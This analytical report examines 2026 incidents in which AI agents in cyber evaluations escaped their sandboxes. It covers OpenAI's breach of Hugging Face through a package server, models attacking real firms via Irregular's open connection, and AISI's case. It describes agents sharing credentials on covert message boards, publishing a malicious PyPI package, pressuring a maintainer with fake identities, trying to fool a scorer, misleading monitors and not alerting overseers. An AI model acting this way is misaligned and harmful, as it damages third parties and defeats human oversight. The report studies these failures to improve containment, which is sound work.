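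AISI allowed internet access to provide tools and to reproduce an attacker's conditions. An offline package store could have supplied many of the tools. Only live access fully reproduces an attacker's conditions, but a mock network with cached documentation comes close enough for many tests and puts no outsiders at risk. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its testers will have to justify internet access each time. Anthropic says that when outside evaluators need internet access to test a pre-release model, it will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the test's scope.

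### Why finding no escape does not prove isolation

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before models escaped from it in July. Testing can prove that a sandbox has a gap, but not that it has none, because each test covers only one model, with one budget, in one configuration.

Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 0.1 percent of runs. The chance of no escape in 300 test runs is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent, so the sandbox would probably pass. Over the next 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. These figures assume that the runs are independent and the model stays the same. In practice, the next model is likely to be better at escaping, and one run may leave behind something that helps another.

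Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the token budget across their tasks as a whole, and they warn against ruling out a weakness just because no model exploited it at a given budget. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had crashed and left the model unable to continue, so these failures don't show that the model had run out of approaches to try.

Testers also look mainly for weaknesses they have thought of. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended escape paths, two of which used default login credentials in the virtual-machine layer. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one such discovery as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams design the setup.

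Escape tests are still worth running because engineers can close the gaps they reveal, but a simpler design gives a better reason for confidence than a longer series of tests that find no escape. An operator can check a virtual machine's configuration to confirm that it has no network card, but no inspection can rule out unknown flaws in a large package server. Even a sandbox with no network has to return results to the control program. AISI has said that agents may one day try to attack that program from inside the sandbox, so the program should also treat everything it receives as untrusted.

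## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. About 700 agents took part, each a separate run of a model with its own task and sandbox. They got out of their sandboxes through a package server that OpenAI let them use. Other agents had reached the internet through the same server in May. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the work either continued or soon resumed.

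Most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report and a shorter account on August 26. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research independently studied how the agents behaved from July 7 to 13, but their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response.

| What the agents did | When | Who at OpenAI noticed, and when |
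|---|---|---|
| Began leaving each other messages on the package server | May 12 | An internal team in late May; responders on June 27 |
| Reached the internet through the server | May 26 | An internal team, at around the same time |
| Took administrator control of the server | June 26 | Responders on July 5 |
| Reached the internet again after a rebuild | July 8 | Responders by July 20 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | Responders on July 20 |
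| Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | July 19 | Responders the same day |

### The opening in the sandbox

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

In its first statement on the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach the Artifactory package server, which could reach the internet.

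Many workloads shared a credential for the server. This credential also let them store files that other runs could read, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could find each other.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began during training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get out through the package server, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

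On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed message board activity and "instances of disallowed internet access" around the same time. The route stayed open, and agents used it again in June.

Any account of what would have stopped the July breach is an inference. A package server with no internet connection would probably have closed this route regardless of the server's flaws, but it would not have closed every route. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated workload used leaked login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, which they reached through a different service that gave some workloads limited web access. OpenAI found no evidence connecting that episode to the July breach, but the episode shows that the package server was not the only weak point.

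A better decision in late May, to shut down the message board and disconnect the server, would probably have worked too. It might also have changed the model, because the internal research model that drove most of the July attack trained while the message board and the internet route were available. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to June 11. If this was the same model, as seems likely, OpenAI had about two weeks to remove the message board before the model could practice using it.

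On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to take administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open network ports. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

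This was the clearest human error in the sequence, because the alarm had worked and the responders had correctly identified its source. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but one possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so a real escape is easy to dismiss as part of the exercise. Stopping the run would probably have limited what those agents did over the following week. Whether it would have protected Hugging Face depends on what OpenAI did before starting the next run.

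### The restart on July 7

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it went down. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and add-ons that could run commands, evidence that the agents had administrator-level control. The responders took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI then rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to the manufacturer, JFrog, on July 6 and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

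The responders had repaired a compromised server without realizing that agents were coordinating and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Yet an internal team had seen the message board in late May, and the June 27 responders had identified it eight days before. Each important fact was known to someone at OpenAI, but the facts had not reached the people in charge of the response.

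The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest test runs that the METR and Redwood investigators examined. Agents also set up a new message board that day, despite the removal of the shared credential, because they had found a way to leave messages without it.

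On July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package server by exploiting flaws that the rebuild had not fixed.

Keeping the server connected was probably a mistake. OpenAI had closed one route, but any new flaw in the server could still open another. The direct connection failed on July 9, which suggests that the agents would have had a much harder time getting out if OpenAI had stocked the server with packages in advance and disconnected it on July 5.

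Delaying the tests would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to change this design. Restarting a week later with the same server would probably have delayed the breach by only a week. The people who decided to restart would have been more likely to see this if they had known that agents had been getting out since May.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11 it used a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain secret credentials from a production server. That afternoon another agent began running commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator or host-level access across several clusters.

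They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later company statement that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The agents therefore did much less damage than their access would have allowed.

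Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to sort security signals, and cut off access on July 13. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers instead.

Someone outside OpenAI had left working credentials in a public dataset, which contributed to the breach. Tighter permissions on Hugging Face's servers might have confined the agents to fewer machines, though this is also an inference. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. No decision at OpenAI could have stopped the breach at this stage, because nobody there knew about it.

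### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Hugging Face's technical report, OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By July 19 agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts connected to the package server. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they took control of an underlying machine through a Linux flaw that was already public. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the tool flagged the activity.

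Both kinds of control were too weak here. The Linux flaw was recent, but promptly installing an update, if one was available, would probably have closed that particular path. Even without the update, a faster shutdown could have prevented much of the day's damage. An automatic shutdown could have started before responders worked out what was happening.

On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach. The companies compared other evidence and realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21.

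#### Would better monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, because agents had reached the internet just over three days before they first got secrets out of Hugging Face, and they often wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent described its work as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

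Still, the estimate probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. A page also helps only if the person who receives it acts, and on June 27 responders got an alert, found the cause and let the run continue. An extra day's warning would probably have prevented the breach under OpenAI's new rules, which require responders to pause a run if they cannot quickly rule out a serious problem. It is less clear that it would have prevented the breach under the practices of early July.

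### Why the agents kept going

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, since the benchmark's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in about 30 to 40 percent of its target programs, as Greenblatt and two METR colleagues note. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

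The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said at first that they broke in to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their instructions said they had to use the intended flaw, and they believed the scorer would check whether they had done so. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

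The message board made the agents more capable and less restrained. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, passing on credentials and techniques that most of them could not have found alone. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

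Training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as one of the training runs that produced the main model progressed.

### Three explanations

The sandbox was poorly built because the server connected it to the internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." An engineer could have seen that connection without knowing about any particular flaw, and by July agents had already used it. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair defense against the charge of leaving a known flaw unfixed, but it doesn't justify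 the design.

Others blame OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account published the same day says "should have". But staff did respond on July 5. They took the server offline within a day and fixed the flaw they had found, yet agents were back on the internet by July 8, so a fast response would not have been enough without a better understanding of the problem.

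The third explanation is that the model was misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will look for new holes.

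OpenAI's later experiments support the view that model behavior matters. In ExploitGym tests, the instructions and surrounding software from its public products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven agents would probably have done much less than 700, but they might still have broken into Hugging Face, because a single agent found the credentials that made the break-in possible.

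The sandbox explanation fits this breach best. Disconnecting the package server would probably have kept these agents off the internet, even if the model and the staff's mistakes had been the same. The failure to respond explains why the server was still connected six weeks after agents first got out through it. Cotra's argument is more persuasive about future models than about July, when the agents still needed a connected server to get past OpenAI's network controls.

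## Checking, monitoring and stopping evaluations

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to exploit a flaw in a package server to get online. In the other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, a route to the internet was already open, either by mistake or by choice. Those incidents tested the procedures around an evaluation more than the strength of the sandbox. A careful evaluation follows roughly this order:

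1. The developer and the tester agree on the scope, meaning which systems the model may attack and which tools and connections it may use.
2. They verify that the environment is as isolated as they intended.
3. They confirm that the model can solve the task within the scope.
4. They give the model its instructions.
5. They monitor the run.
6. They stop it if the model leaves the scope.
7. They review the records.

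### The open connection at Irregular

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic counts the six runs as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of them. All six took place in or through the environments of Irregular, a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for several leading AI developers.

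Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew until the July review.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that instead, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data.

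In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read in the fictional company's documents that new employees install a certain Python package, which did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the security company's database.

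In the third incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped after recognizing that the target was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, in a run the first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. It also means at least six months passed between the first known break-in and the discovery of the open connection.

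Three other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a basic flaw in a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The next day Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company after Irregular's misconfiguration gave it internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

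Google had known about the incident since late July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google stayed silent because the model did no damage and stopped when it detected the mistake. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities. But both of its reasons concern the model's behavior, and other developers and testers could have learned from the failed isolation regardless of how the model behaved.

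In August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* said its customers' disclosures all referred to the same underlying issue. The four developers' cases therefore look more like a common-cause failure than four separate failures, with one supplier's mistake affecting competitors who had no other connection.

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The open connection is therefore more likely to be the common fault than the unlucky choice of a company name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular also said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's case was still secret at the time.

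### The UK institute's deliberate connection

AISI's July incident had a different cause, because its testers had intentionally given the agents internet access. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

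Staff also contained the incident quickly once they knew about it. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The unauthorized activity had begun on July 25, so the delay was in detecting it. AISI had general security monitoring but none designed for this evaluation. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

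### Checks before the run

#### Agreeing on the scope

None of Anthropic's prompts in the four Irregular incidents specified which systems were in scope. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the matching name did include the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because instructions can identify a target without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

AISI's prompt was more specific, listing the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But according to OpenAI, it didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had provided the connection for downloading tools, and some agents used it to approach real people. The scope therefore has to state what the model may use a connection for, as well as which machines it may attack.

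A written agreement, which is a procedural control, also helps the people involved. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees with testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Software can enforce part of an agreement by using the same list of permitted addresses to configure the firewall and the monitor.

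#### Verifying isolation

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check is to run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact outside addresses. This might have revealed the problem in the first incident, in which the model's container had direct internet access.

This check could easily have missed the other two incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's later assessment, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the task, while the research model routed its traffic through the machines it was attacking. A proper check therefore has to cover every machine the model might take over, including its targets.

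Before a series of runs, Anthropic also wants the tested model to look for weaknesses in its sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should closely supervise this search, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report it.

The names used in an evaluation also need checking. Irregular had done a background check on its fictional company but missed the real domain, which was not widely known. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. A tester could avoid domain checks by using an address that ends in .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But the address would look artificial, and a model with an open connection could still search for a company with a similar name.

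Time pressure makes these checks easy to skip. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Software could enforce the isolation check by blocking the test from launching until the check passes. Forgetting the check would then delay the test instead of leaving a connection open.

#### Confirming that the task can be solved

An agent that can't complete its task by permitted means is more likely to try others, as OpenAI's agents did on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. Anthropic therefore asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable.

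The incidents suggest that one check at the start of a run is not enough. The research model's target shut down automatically mid-run, after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. Both tasks were solvable at the start but became impossible later. Software could monitor the target throughout and end the run if the target becomes unreachable.

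Agents also need a working way to end a task they can't complete. The Opus 4.6 version recognized that its task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working exit command and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. In replays that started when the model discovered its target was gone, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was already considering whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40 percent of the time. An exit command is easy to add, and one available early enough would probably have prevented this break-in.

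Making a task solvable doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within bounds. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But in other runs, agents took unauthorized actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

### What the prompt can and can't do

Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and can lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

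Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, and it later treated further signs of the real internet as proof that the simulation was realistic. Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

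In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The longer investigation led it to conclude that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

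Researchers in the investigation also measured how well instructions work by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A reminder is much better than nothing, but most of its effect can disappear within a few turns, and these runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the replays, the model was already on a harmful course before the reminder, so the same words might work better at the start of a run. Software could repeat the reminder before every action, but the experiment did not test that.

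Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission than to evidence that its target was real. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

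OpenAI measured the reduction of more than 100-fold in its ExploitGym tests when it replaced the brief, generic prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of a public product. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI's report attributes it to ChatGPT's software in one passage and to the software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the result doesn't show how much the prompt alone contributed.

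This reduction is valuable, but the prompt does not close any connection or remove any credential, so a model that does try to get out has the same routes as before. Developers also run these tests many thousands of times, so even a rare attempt has many chances to occur. And a test of what a model could do for a criminal has to allow for the criminal deleting the prompt.

Better training has similar limits. In simulated hacking tests whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates are probably inflated because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, but they are still too high to justify leaving a connection open and relying on the model.

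### Monitoring a test that is supposed to look like an attack

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The Irregular runs lasted many hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to catch them.

Ordinary security monitors look for hacking, but nearly everything a model does in a hacking test is hacking. Irregular says that most existing tools flag the permitted attacks too. The forbidden actions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

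Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents from July:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking in public products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's automatic approval system | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Review of transcripts after the run | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged it, mainly because the model wrote about the harm |

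The public classifiers did best but are useless for this purpose. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack, so they would also have stopped every legitimate hacking test. A useful monitor needs information about the scope of the exercise. Anthropic now asks partners to give the monitor this information and have it follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity.

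A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as help it. The transcript review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. For the research model, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, because it flagged nothing in the actions and results alone. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases. Anthropic says it is working to make its transcript review more robust to biased reasoning.

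A simple rule can detect some violations without interpretation. If a test is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to an outside address means that something is wrong, regardless of the model's reasoning. A rule that flags such connections would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular in January.

Anthropic has built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behavior from the incidents, though known failures are easier to catch than new ones.

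### Who has to act to stop a run

OpenAI has changed how its staff must respond to monitoring alarms. The systems that monitor its models' reasoning should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

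The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue. They would now need a good reason to do that. The rule is still slow compared with how quickly a model can act. If each of the two steps took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after detection, about as long as Claude's malicious package was available on PyPI.

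OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. That would turn part of the procedure into a mechanism. The difference between the arrangements shows up when people fail to respond or respond wrongly:

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | If someone wrongly dismisses the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The run continues | The run continues |
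| OpenAI's planned automatic termination | The run ends | The run continues |
| Anthropic's blocking classifier | The run has already ended | The run has already ended, unless someone restarts it |

The planned system would therefore protect against a sleeping responder but not against a repeat of June 27, when staff answered the alarm and made the wrong decision. Anthropic's design protects against both failures, as long as the classifier detects the problem.

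Automatic stops sometimes end legitimate runs because of false alarms. This would be a serious drawback for a service with customers, but testers can usually restart an evaluation. Automatic stops are harder to use in training, because a model might learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Anthropic says it modified the version of its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this.

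Stopping an evaluation quickly also can't undo what a model has already done outside the evaluation environment. PyPI's own security systems removed Claude's package, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. One of AISI's agents had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

### Searching the records

Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without a review of the records, the incidents might never have been discovered.

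Reviews can also miss incidents. In Anthropic's first search, an AI agent looked through the transcripts quickly but overlooked the set containing the January incident. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

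Human reviewers can also make mistakes. When Anthropic examined how it checks its training environments, it found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. For the four incidents, Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, and it will let those employees share confidential information.

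## Should engineering controls come first?

SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* quotes Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, on the lesson of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July: "don't rely on intent, rely on controls." That advice leaves open which controls to build first. The usual argument for engineering has four steps:

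1. A control that needs no human action at the moment of danger fails less often than one that does.
2. Capable attackers and capable models will find any lapse.
3. Engineers can check an engineered limit in advance, but a company can only sample whether its staff follow rules.
4. A company should therefore put its effort into engineering controls first.

Every company needs both engineering and procedural controls, so the conclusion is about where the next dollar or hour should go. It matches the ranking in the hierarchy of controls, but that ranking comes from hazards that, unlike attackers, don't look for gaps. Nuclear weapons sites and high-containment biology laboratories are a better test because they have combined barriers with strict rules for decades and some of their failures are public.

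### Controls that work without anyone acting

Most reported incidents in high-containment laboratories involve human error. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, Klotz (2019) reviewed 749 incident reports filed from 2009 to 2015 by US laboratories working with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and attributed 79.3 percent to human error. In a separate set of 128 reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the share was 67.2 percent. Klotz concluded that even the best laboratory design will not prevent a release.

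These percentages don't compare failure rates, although they seem to support the first premise. Suppose a laboratory has 50 incidents a year from human error and 50 from equipment. If better equipment prevents 40 of the equipment failures, the share due to human error rises from 50 to 83 percent, even though the number of human errors hasn't changed. A high share of human error could therefore mean that the engineering is working well.

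The share of causes attributed to human factors also depends on how the reporting form is worded. Canada requires laboratories to report exposures and their causes. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) found that human factors rose from around 10 percent of cited causes in the program's early years to around 25 percent later. They suggest that a 2018 change to the form, which added examples of human factors, may explain the increase.

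*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures, with an average of 2.35 causes each. Human factors contributed to 62 percent of them and equipment to 34 percent. Equipment also contributed to about 32 percent of the 361 exposures from 2016 to 2022. Most of the pathogens in the 2024 incidents did not need high containment, so the figures may not apply to the most secure laboratories. Still, equipment's part in about a third of exposures suggests that engineered controls need regular checks and maintenance.

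The types of human error are more informative than the total. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019), needle sticks and similar punctures, plus spills and drops, made up about 90 percent of the skill-based errors in the NIH reports. These are slips of the hand, which more instruction in the rules is unlikely to prevent. Klotz recommends blunt plastic needles for moving liquids between containers, since only injections need a sharp one. A blunt needle makes the same slip much less dangerous, which is better evidence for the first premise than any of the percentages.

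The main objection to putting engineering controls first is that people still configure them, maintain them and make exceptions to them. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, broke out in Surrey, England. The *Sixth Report* of the parliamentary Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills said the virus almost certainly came from a laboratory site at Pirbright. *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (Farmers Weekly, 2007) says the most likely source was a pipe carrying waste water from a vaccine company's facility to the final treatment plant. Tree roots had broken into the pipe. *Health and Safety Executive finds severe failings at the Pirbright laboratory* (Peacock, 2007) lists poor record keeping, maintenance and monitoring among the site's failings.

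The pipe did not depend on anyone acting at the moment of danger, and it still failed. Backup equipment can fail too. Relias Media's *Is it safe?* describes how a maximum-containment laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost both main and backup power in 2007. The outage shut down the negative air pressure that keeps contaminated air inside.

Defenders of engineering controls can reply that a pipe gives people months or years to find a fault, while a needle slips in a second. This helps only if someone uses that time to look. The network connection at Irregular stayed open for at least six months before anyone noticed. The first premise therefore holds at the moment of danger, but over the whole life of a control it holds only if someone maintains the control.

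### Finding the gaps

Insiders often learn about lapses without searching for them. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, and every employee knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

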